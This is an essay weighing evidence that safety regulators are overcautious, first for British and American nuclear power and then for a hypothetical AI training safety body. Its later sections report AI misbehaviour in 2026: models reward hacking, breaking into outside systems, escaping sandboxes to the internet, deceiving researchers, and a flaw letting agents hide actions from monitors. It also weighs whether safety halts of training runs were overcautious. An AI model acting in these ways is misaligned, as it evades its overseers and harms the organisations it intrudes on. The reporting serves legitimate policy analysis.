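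One of Fingleton's cases can serve as a test of the rule. When British regulators assessed the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, its designers added filters to the ventilation system. These cut the dose from emissions by about 0.0001 millisieverts a year, one ten-thousandth of the legal limit for the public. If 100,000 people each received that full reduction for 60 years, the model would predict 0.03 fewer deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, the filters were worth £60,000, or £600,000 with the most generous multiplier. Fingleton gives no price but calls the change expensive, so it would probably have failed the rule as written.

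### How the exposure rule absorbs a saving

If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the multiplier is ten, an operator has to spend up to £20 million to prevent one death. Suppose two radiation shields would each prevent one death, and one costs £16 million and the other £30 million. The operator installs only the cheaper one. Then a new construction method halves both prices, to £8 million and £15 million. Both shields now cost less than the limit, so the operator has to install both, and its safety spending rises by £7 million to £23 million.

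This result is not absurd, since the second shield now prevents a death at a cost within the rule's limit. Whether the spending is excessive depends on that limit, which is £20 million. With a limit of £2 million, the operator would have installed neither shield, before or after the invention.

*Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), a book by the engineer Jack Devanney, makes the stronger claim that regulators treat a safety measure as reasonable as long as nuclear power can still compete. How much they demand then depends on the price of alternatives such as coal instead of the danger of the reactor. Suppose electricity costs 6 cents a unit from coal and 5 cents from a reactor. Regulators can demand safety measures that add a cent. If a better turbine cuts the reactor's cost to 4 cents, they can demand measures that add two cents, so nuclear power never becomes cheaper than coal.

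American rules only partly fit this description. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limited how much plants could be required to spend on equipment that reduces routine emissions. Under the usual conversion from radiation dose to deaths, the limit is about $2 million per death prevented, and it does not change if turbines get cheaper. But it did not cover protection against accidents, which accounted for many of the most expensive demands.

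British regulators moved the stopping point in 2006, when they lowered some of their dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. They acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Operators who had reduced doses therefore faced a stricter target. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. Dividing that by the model's 5% risk per sievert (1,000 millisieverts) gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a plant, so one transatlantic flight gives the same dose as four years at the target.

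Defenders of the targets say the targets only mark the point where inspectors should stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that both sides treat them as real objectives. The same thing happens with "relevant good practice", the established methods that inspectors use as a benchmark. At Sizewell B, Britain's newest working reactor, operators may lift spent fuel no higher than 30 centimetres. Some inspectors wanted to apply that limit to the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose fuel pool is on an upper floor. One way to comply was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took a lot of time and money.

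### Requirements that changed during construction

A new rule is much more expensive to meet once a plant is half built. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including ones that controlled emergency cooling. The NRC later required plants to keep the cables of main and backup systems apart, so that one fire could not disable both. Engineers could redraw the cable routes if a plant was still being designed, but in a half-built plant crews had to remove finished work, wait for new drawings, reinstall the cables and document everything for the inspectors, while the owner paid interest on the money already spent.

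The physicist Bernard Cohen considered changes like this the main reason for the rise in American costs. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), he wrote that a large plant completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, and one of the same size completed in 1983 cost $1.7 billion. Consumer prices slightly more than doubled in that time, so the real cost rose four- to fivefold. He attributed a fourfold increase to regulation. Between the early and late 1970s, he reported, new requirements raised the amount of steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, concrete by 27%, piping by 50% and electrical cable by 36%.

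These materials alone can't explain a fourfold increase. Much of the rest was labour. Cohen compared labour costs at typical nuclear plants with those at the best American projects and at coal plants, in 1987 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

| Type of labour | Typical nuclear plant | Best nuclear plants | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 56 |
| Field supervision | 320 | 65 | 50 |
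| All labour | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, Cohen attributes the difference between typical and best plants to "regulatory turbulence", his term for rules that changed during construction. But the best plants had the same federal regulator as the others. Some may have had lucky timing or better managers. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also found wide differences between plants in 1984. The owners of one reactor in Washington State had spent $2.1 billion and stopped work with it 60% complete, while other plants produced reliable, cheap electricity.

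Changing rules may also have altered who paid for mistakes. In the 1960s manufacturers sold some reactors at a fixed price. Devanney argues in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that such contracts can't survive when a regulator can change the rules after the parties sign. After these contracts ended, utilities bore the risk and, with state regulators' approval, passed the extra cost on to their customers. Manufacturers also had another reason to stop offering fixed prices, because they had lost heavily on those plants.

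### What the cost studies measure

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of rising costs. Across the 107 American plants it examined, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor. For three of the four designs that American utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

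They then used a federal database that divides the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes made up 72% of the increase in cost, although the reactor stayed the same. The database's compilers blamed new safety rules, constant redesign, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

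Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. From 1976 to 1987 the design did not change, but the amount of concrete workers installed per hour fell by about half, and the amount of steel by 40%. After 1987 most of the increase came from a new design with passive cooling, which relies on natural air flow instead of pumps and operators. The new design needed a steel shell five times as thick.

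The researchers attribute roughly 30% of the building's extra cost to interruptions of construction by safety staff, including the regulator's inspectors. They attribute about another 30% to research and development, and the remaining 40% or so to a decline in performance that no regulation directly required.

That 30% applies to the containment building, whose direct cost is 3–4% of the plant's total, so it is not regulation's share of the cost of a whole reactor. For the building itself, the figure may be too low, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the slowdown from stricter quality standards as research and development, and they accept that safety rules may also have indirectly damaged morale. For the rest of the plant, it may be too high, because the containment building is the largest structure that has to meet nuclear safety standards.

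### Other reasons for the high costs

Poor site management clearly accounted for part of the problem. In interviews that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. Output per hour also fell across American construction, but by only about 14% over the period studied.

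American utilities also built few identical plants. Two plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it. Earlier research found that costs fell in France when the same firm built the same model several times. A regulator can encourage standard designs, but in the United States dozens of separate utilities chose what to order.

High interest rates made delays more expensive. If a builder spends $1 billion evenly over six years and pays 6% interest until the plant opens, the total cost is about $1.2 billion. Doubling either the construction time or the interest rate raises it to about $1.4 billion, and doubling both raises it to $2.1 billion. American builders faced both long delays and high interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Regulators caused some of the delay but did not set interest rates.

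Utilities also overestimated demand for electricity. It had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and companies had ordered far more plants than they needed. They cancelled every reactor ordered from 1974 to 1978, along with many coal plants. Some deliberately slowed construction of the reactors they kept, which added interest and made the plants look even more expensive.

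Strict regulation may also have been justified. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of nuclear power, agrees with Cohen that it raised costs. In *Science Meets Dismal Subject*, he says supporters of nuclear power failed to foresee most of a sixfold rise in real costs, which he attributes to more complex and extensive plants and closer surveillance by regulators. In a 1981 book, he argued that each reactor had to become safer as the number of reactors grew. If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, there will be one every 1,000 years on average with ten reactors and one every 100 years with 100. If the public will accept no more accidents than before, each of the 100 reactors must be ten times safer.

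### Reactors in other countries

If regulation caused the American increase, countries with steadier rules should have seen smaller increases. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016). They compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost to build without interest, as if it were finished in one night.

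American costs rose much faster than those elsewhere. Costs rose less in France, stayed roughly level in Japan after 1980, and fell by about half in South Korea between 1971 and 2008. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, a magazine article about the study, goes further and blames the American increase largely on regulation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But Eash-Gates and colleagues note that costs were already rising before 1979.

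In a sharply critical 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of long construction times, that including early demonstration reactors distorts the trend, and that Lovering and her co-authors had chosen their data selectively. Alexander Gilbert and colleagues argued in a second reply that overnight costs also leave out the financial risk of projects that run late and over budget. Lovering's team defended overnight costs as a fair way to compare countries with different interest rates.

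If regulators caused much of the delay, cost figures that leave out interest understate the harm they did. The South Korean figures are hard to check because outside auditors have verified few of the reported costs. Even if they are accurate, regulation was not the only difference between South Korea and the United States. In South Korea, one state-owned utility built a series of similar plants, usually several on the same site.

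### Deaths from missing nuclear power

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists then at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. They calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels, mainly coal, had produced the reactors' electricity instead. They used death rates from European research of about 29 deaths per terawatt hour for coal and 3 for gas, mostly from air pollution. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that wind power and energy savings could have replaced some of the reactors, in which case fewer people would have died than Kharecha and Hansen estimated.

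The figure of 1.84 million covers deaths prevented by reactors that were built. The number of deaths caused by not building a reactor depends on what replaces it. A large, one-gigawatt reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At Kharecha and Hansen's rates, generating that much from coal instead would cause about 200 deaths a year, and generating it from gas would cause about 20. If a utility cancelled the reactor because nobody needed the power, the cancellation may have caused no deaths.

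One of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C in England should produce about 12 terawatt hours a year. If gas plants supplied that power during a delay, about 34 people would die at these rates for each year lost. The British filters would have prevented 0.03 deaths in 60 years, so a delay of about eight hours would cancel their whole benefit for a reactor of that size. Modern gas plants may be much cleaner than those behind the estimate, but even if the rate for gas is ten times too high, a delay of about three days would cancel the benefit.

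Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. All the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and utilities imported fossil fuels to replace them. Electricity prices rose by up to 38%, depending on the region. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 4,600. These figures exclude any deaths from the extra air pollution.

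Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of Germany's decision to close about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. They used hourly data and machine learning to predict how each power plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper put the extra deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year and the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths. According to the researchers, even high estimates of the cost of nuclear accidents and waste were much lower.

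### Regulators and elected governments

The overcaution argument is about officials who can stop something and expect to be blamed if it goes wrong, so only some of these losses are evidence for it.

| Loss | Who decided | Does it test the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| German closures, 2011 | Government and parliament | No |
| Japanese shutdown, 2011–12 | National government and local governors | No |
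| Slow restarts in Japan from 2013 | Regulator, governors and courts | Partly |
| Closure of Shoreham, New York | State government | No |
| Cancelled American orders | Utilities | Partly |
| Costly changes to British designs | Regulators and companies | Yes |

In Germany, the government's reactor safety commission reviewed the plants after Fukushima and did not call for their immediate closure, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition closed eight reactors. In Japan, the prime minister asked one utility to shut its plant in May 2011. The country's other plants stopped for routine inspections and could not restart, because the government demanded new tests and local governors withheld their consent. Japan's present regulator was not created until September 2012. It introduced stricter standards in 2013 and then took years to review most applications, so it bears some responsibility for the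 later deaths.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an even clearer case of politicians overruling a regulator. State and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the governor negotiated the plant's closure. The NRC still granted it a full-power licence in April 1989. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never sold any electricity.

Politicians avoid blame too, as Weaver argued, and a safety official may be reacting to pressure from them. But the German and Japanese governments were also accountable for jobs and electricity prices, and they could weigh the benefits of nuclear power. Their decisions were due in large part to voters who opposed it.

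### The British taskforce

The most direct evidence about regulators comes from Britain. In 2025 the government asked John Fingleton, an economist who had run the country's competition authority, to review nuclear regulation with four experts. His first explanation for high costs and delays is that the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success", and that inconsistent support from politicians makes this worse. This is almost exactly the overcaution argument. He also blames a preference for correct procedure over good results, and the lack of any incentive for regulators or operators to serve the public interest.

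Much of the caution he describes came from the companies, which rarely challenged a regulator's decision because they feared delay and damage to their reputation. One operator gave up modular construction methods, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike them, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. Many nuclear companies are close to monopolies and have little reason to resist an expensive demand. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

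Fingleton also cites an independent study of the ONR's culture. It found that staff, who were supposed to be open-minded, fair and supportive, also acted to protect the organisation's reputation and avoid risk. This is closer than anything in the cost studies to evidence that blame causes overcaution, but Fingleton lists other causes too. Up to six regulators can oversee one defence project, inexperienced staff tend to make overly cautious decisions, and campaigners had brought seven legal challenges against Hinkley Point C and its planned successor, Sizewell C.

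The report has limits as evidence. Ministers had asked for radical reforms, and the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. To let people speak openly, the taskforce did not cite individual responses or the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders can't easily check the cases. The report doesn't estimate how much of the cost of British reactors comes from excessive caution. Recent projects in Finland, France and the United States had similar delays and overruns under different regulators.

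### What the government has done since

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, agreed that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. The main changes are:

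- a new law that lets the ONR consider economic growth, climate change and national security
- a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators
- an expert panel to define which risks are tolerable, due to report by June 2026
- a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate"

In the plan, the government calls the target of 0.02 millisieverts overly conservative but keeps the linear no-threshold model and the legal dose limits. It therefore blames how people apply the exposure rule, not the assumption behind it.

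The regulators have made some changes themselves. The ONR now coordinates the others on large projects and has issued new guidance on safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). In *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article for Innovation News Network, the ONR repeated the taskforce's finding that a tendency towards caution had taken hold, apparently without disputing it. By November the regulators planned to cut the review of a reactor design from three or four years to two, according to UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*.

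The harder parts of the reform are late. At the end of September 2026, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue. Until those definitions are clarified, inspectors have no new official answer on how safe is safe enough. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* also warns that the government's nuclear programme needs more than better regulation.

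### How much of this was fear of blame?

The Three Mile Island accident comes closest to a natural test, because it suddenly increased the blame officials could expect after another accident. About two million people nearby received an average dose of roughly 0.01 millisieverts, which would cause about one death under the linear no-threshold model. The NRC then issued no operating licences for almost a year. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that nuclear workers installed much less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979.

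Officials may have acted this way because they feared blame or because they had learned from the accident, and the cost data can't show which. The accident showed that a small fault could destroy a reactor when operators misread their instruments, and that many plants shared the same weaknesses in training and control-room design. Anyone who had thought a meltdown almost impossible had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

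Fear of blame probably accounts for only a modest part of the American cost increase. Regulation was one of several causes, and some of the new rules dealt with dangers that Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island had exposed. Changing the rules during construction was wasteful even where the new rules were sensible. The NRC later adopted a rule that makes its staff consider the cost before imposing new requirements on licensed plants.

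The evidence of overcaution is stronger in Britain, where Fingleton's cases suggest that regulators and companies often went beyond what the exposure rule required. But the law also contributed. Burning gas instead of using nuclear fuel causes illness and carbon emissions, and Fingleton notes that regulators could not take these harms into account in individual decisions. In terms of the blame model, the law set the weight on the forgone benefit to zero, so even an inspector with no fear of blame could not have counted the 34 deaths from a year's delay.

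## How far this evidence applies to AI training

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's concern for its reputation, has also asked whether the agency's methods would work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. They argue that this works for drugs because the product is identifiable, the firms are known, the risks are measurable, and the regulator can observe both tests and development. They doubt that frontier AI (the most advanced models) meets these conditions yet, though it might later.

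They take no position on whether the FDA's veto does more good than harm. But their conditions also matter for the overcaution argument, because critics can only show that a safety body stops too much if someone can say what the body stopped and how dangerous that was.

### What the body would be approving

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because a drug is the same molecule in the first trial and in the pharmacy, whereas an AI model can change after approval. Developers can train it on new data or connect it to new software, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that either can alter how dangerous it is. It is unclear how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one.

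A training run is easier to define in some ways, since it has a starting date and uses a known set of chips, but its content can change along the way. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training, changed some of the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. A safety body would need a rule on whether such a restart requires new clearance. This restart happened in the middle of a phase, so none of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would have caught it.

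A halt can cover only part of a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped some kinds of computing work after an incident in July, then decided case by case which could resume.

The body could become like the research ethics boards that reviewed harmless record-keeping if every change of this sort needs approval, but exempting nearly all of them would let the laboratory make important changes that nobody reviews.

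### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning how to detect the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of similar knowledge about catastrophic AI risks may be the greatest obstacle to approval regulation.

AI developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

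This happened to some extent in 2026. After its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed such serious problems. It then added tests for this behaviour. OpenAI did the same after its own incident, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests and the newer Astra in none. Both models ran without their usual safeguards.

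Developers can therefore measure a danger fairly well after it has occurred, which helps with accidents that are likely to recur but not with one that could only happen once.

When nobody can measure the risk, the decision depends more on the members' opinions and fears. A nervous member can defend almost any halt by describing a disaster that no test rules out, while clean test results let a member who wants to please the laboratory justify almost any clearance. Carpenter and Ezell warn against automatically choosing the strictest response because an imagined outcome is horrific.

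Critics of the body would have the same difficulty. Isakov and colleagues could compare the FDA's standard with the harm each disease does, but nobody has comparable figures for training runs.

### Whether the body can see the tests

The FDA knows about drug trials because companies must register a drug before giving it to people, and because hospitals and outside statisticians take part. AI developers mostly test their models in private. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI developers with American banks, which regulators monitor with the help of more than 60,000 examiners.

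A safety body inside the laboratory would have a great advantage here because it could follow each run from the start and read test results before anyone edited them. It would also be hard for the laboratory to start a large run without the body knowing.

But insiders miss problems too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that configuration errors in its own software had led it to train models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its thinking. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had also generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, after the evaluations had finished.

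METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The drug system also has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that, after five years, companies had completed 26 of 85 follow-up trials they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

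The report *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI but recommends several preparations before any regulator uses it. A joint laboratory could make some of these preparations more easily than a national regulator because it would own the computers and employ the staff. But it would still not know how likely an accident is, so the hardest of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions would remain unmet.

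### The people who would complain

Halting a training run would bring protests from the staff who had prepared it and the governments that had paid for it. MacAskill's project would have only nine founding governments, and each would know whom to complain to. The model of client complaints therefore predicts that a safety body would be less prone to overcaution than the FDA.

Governments would mostly complain about their own losses, though. Suppose the member states would receive 30% of a training run's benefit and people elsewhere the other 70%. If the members complain about losing their share as loudly as they would about an accident, and nobody speaks for the rest, the blame weight on forgone benefits is 0.3. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, the halt threshold is about 0.3% instead of 1%, so the body would still be overcautious when benefits to everyone are counted.

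The laboratory's managers might also complain less than one would expect. British nuclear operators rarely challenged their regulator, partly because they feared delay. Carpenter and Ezell describe a milder version of this among drug companies, which behave well in front of the regulator because their future profits depend on its decisions. A laboratory that needs several clearances a year would have the same reason to stay on good terms with its safety body. But the owners of a joint laboratory would probably appoint the members of its safety body and could replace them, while drug companies don't choose the FDA's leaders.

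### With and without rivals

Evidence from other countries allowed Wardell to show that Americans were waiting for new drugs that British doctors were already prescribing, and allowed Kelsey to show that she had been right about thalidomide, which had been sold abroad. If one project had a monopoly on advanced AI, there would be no similar model abroad for critics to cite as doing good or for the safety body to cite as having done harm.

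If one project has a monopoly, an unnecessary pause may go unnoticed, but an accident would be as visible as ever. The safety body would therefore escape most of the blame for mistaken halts but none of the blame for mistaken clearances. Of all the differences between the settings, this one gives the critics their best argument. It is awkward for MacAskill's proposal, which relies on the monopoly to give the project room to slow down.

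Delay is easy to see when a laboratory has rivals. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a large run by six weeks in November 2026, while Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

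Member governments could read about such a loss in the news and demand an explanation, but they would learn much less about whether the halt was right. If a rival does a similar run with a 1% risk of an accident, the run will probably go well, and the safety body will look timid even if it used the correct threshold. Rivalry therefore pushes the body towards clearing runs, including some that it should stop.

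### Accidents that nobody can undo

A regulator can withdraw a drug or shut down a reactor, but some AI accidents may be impossible to reverse, for instance if a model copies itself to computers that nobody can find. The true loss *L* is then much larger than for most drugs, and the right threshold for halting is much lower. A safety body could therefore reasonably have a record of halts that would be unacceptable at the FDA.

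Fear of blame is also a poor guide to such accidents, because the ceiling on blame would make the body too lax about them.

Regulators have often improved by making mistakes and correcting them, and Carpenter and Ezell hope that AI regulators will do the same. They recognise that the most severe accidents could be hard to recover from, which is an argument for being stricter from the start. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 seem to have been more ordinary and repairable. For incidents like these, the comparison with drugs is closer and overcaution is a greater danger.

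### A new model every few months

Patients can use a good drug for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. If the safety body halts a run and another run produces an equally good model seven weeks later, the public loses seven weeks of whatever the halted model would have done better than existing models.

The loss is larger if later models depend on the halted run. A developer builds several products on one pre-trained model, so a delay in pre-training can hold up all of them. Short delays also add up. Three six-week halts would take up more than a third of a year.

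On the other hand, the safety body would get more practice than a nuclear inspector, who may see only a few new reactors in a career. If it reviewed ten training runs a year, it would soon learn which of its demands the laboratory could meet quickly and which delayed the run.

### The halts of 2026

No safety body of this kind has ruled on a training run, but AI developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. The table covers the main voluntary halts, and its last column lists critics named in the companies' statements or the press reports. Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

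| Who decided | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Condition for restarting | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The July incident, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements in place | Nobody named |
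| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Incidents during outside tests | Automatic detection of escape attempts, with manual review for some | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Flaws fixed and internet access blocked | Nobody named |
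| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | It did not stay within its instructions well enough | None, since a later version replaced it | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of security and alignment | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress | Critics who found it too weak or impossible to verify |

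A government order also suspended Anthropic's models in June. Like the German reactor closures, this is a limited test of a theory about safety officials, because the people who gave the order were responsible for much more than safety.

OpenAI halted runs in the summer because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, and because Astra seemed likely to be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. In August the company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run ten days after that announcement, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

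The September halt began when one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

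GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI cancelled a release rather than a training run. The model had ignored instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers therefore got a better model up to about seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned.

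Anthropic's November delay was still in force in early December. The company said no incident had caused it, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research continued, which made up for some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

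### Were these halts too long?

In the blame model, an overcautious body keeps extending a pause after extra time has stopped making the run much safer. The completed halts don't look like this: except for halts to a few individual environments and experiments, they lasted weeks at most, and the companies used the time for repairs.

The September halt is the easiest to judge. In the earlier example, a 60-day delay did as much harm as 0.05 percentage points of accident risk. At that rate, the 11-day halt did as much harm as about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 11,000. Since OpenAI's agents had found ways to escape, the halt plausibly reduced the risk by more than that. OpenAI could have looked for the same flaws while training continued, but its models would then have spent those 11 days in a system that agents could escape.

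This calculation uses an invented value for the loss. If *L* had been 10 instead of 100, the pause would have had to reduce the risk by ten times as much.

OpenAI's new monitoring may end up using more computing than the halts wasted. The company estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. If OpenAI monitors even a fifth of its computing, the monitoring will use about as much every year as the pause wasted. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size.

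OpenAI has also adopted a very cautious rule for small decisions. If its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many of these pauses may turn out to be unnecessary, but they do little harm as long as each one affects a single activity for a short time. A safety body would need a much better reason to stop a whole training run.

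Most of the public complaints about Anthropic's delay came from people who wanted more delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to give governments time to negotiate.

One complaint from the industry resembles the overcaution argument. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. But he was criticizing the laws Amodei proposed in the same essay, not the six-week delay.

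Anthropic's owners had reason to complain, because the company had sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement. But its share price rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, warns against reading much into the rise, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, so investors may already have taken the delay into account.

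### Signs of too little caution

Five of the six halts in the table came after a model had done something it should not have, although GPT-6.1 Astra had done so only in internal tests. A body with the right threshold would sometimes stop a run before a model caused trouble outside the laboratory. Developers did this too, but less often. Anthropic's rollback in February came before any outside harm. In April, the company stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those environments during that time.

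OpenAI's September incident happened about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run under stricter rules. The timing does not prove that the restart was mistakenly cleared, because that depends on what the company knew in August, and the model involved may have come from different work. But the agents OpenAI ran in September found serious flaws within 11 days, so similar tests before the restart would probably have found some of them.

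Anthropic also reports that its human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer. One would expect this leniency if reviewers wanted to avoid trouble with the colleagues who had built the environments. The reviewers may also have been overworked, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them.

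KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper asked about it. The people responsible for an accident have little reason to fear public blame while it stays secret.

Anthropic had also given itself more freedom to continue training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, had included a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control them. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's explanation, which concerns what would happen if one developer paused alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid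 slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Pausing a training run can do more harm than good if a less careful rival takes over the work. But a developer's small lead over a rival doesn't show that a pause would cause a more dangerous training run elsewhere. The rival may be going ahead anyway, or may be just as careful.

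The change made pauses voluntary but did not end them. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a run although its competitors were still close behind. If a company hasn't promised to pause, it can carry on without the explanation that breaking a promise would require.

### Nobody has counted the mistaken halts

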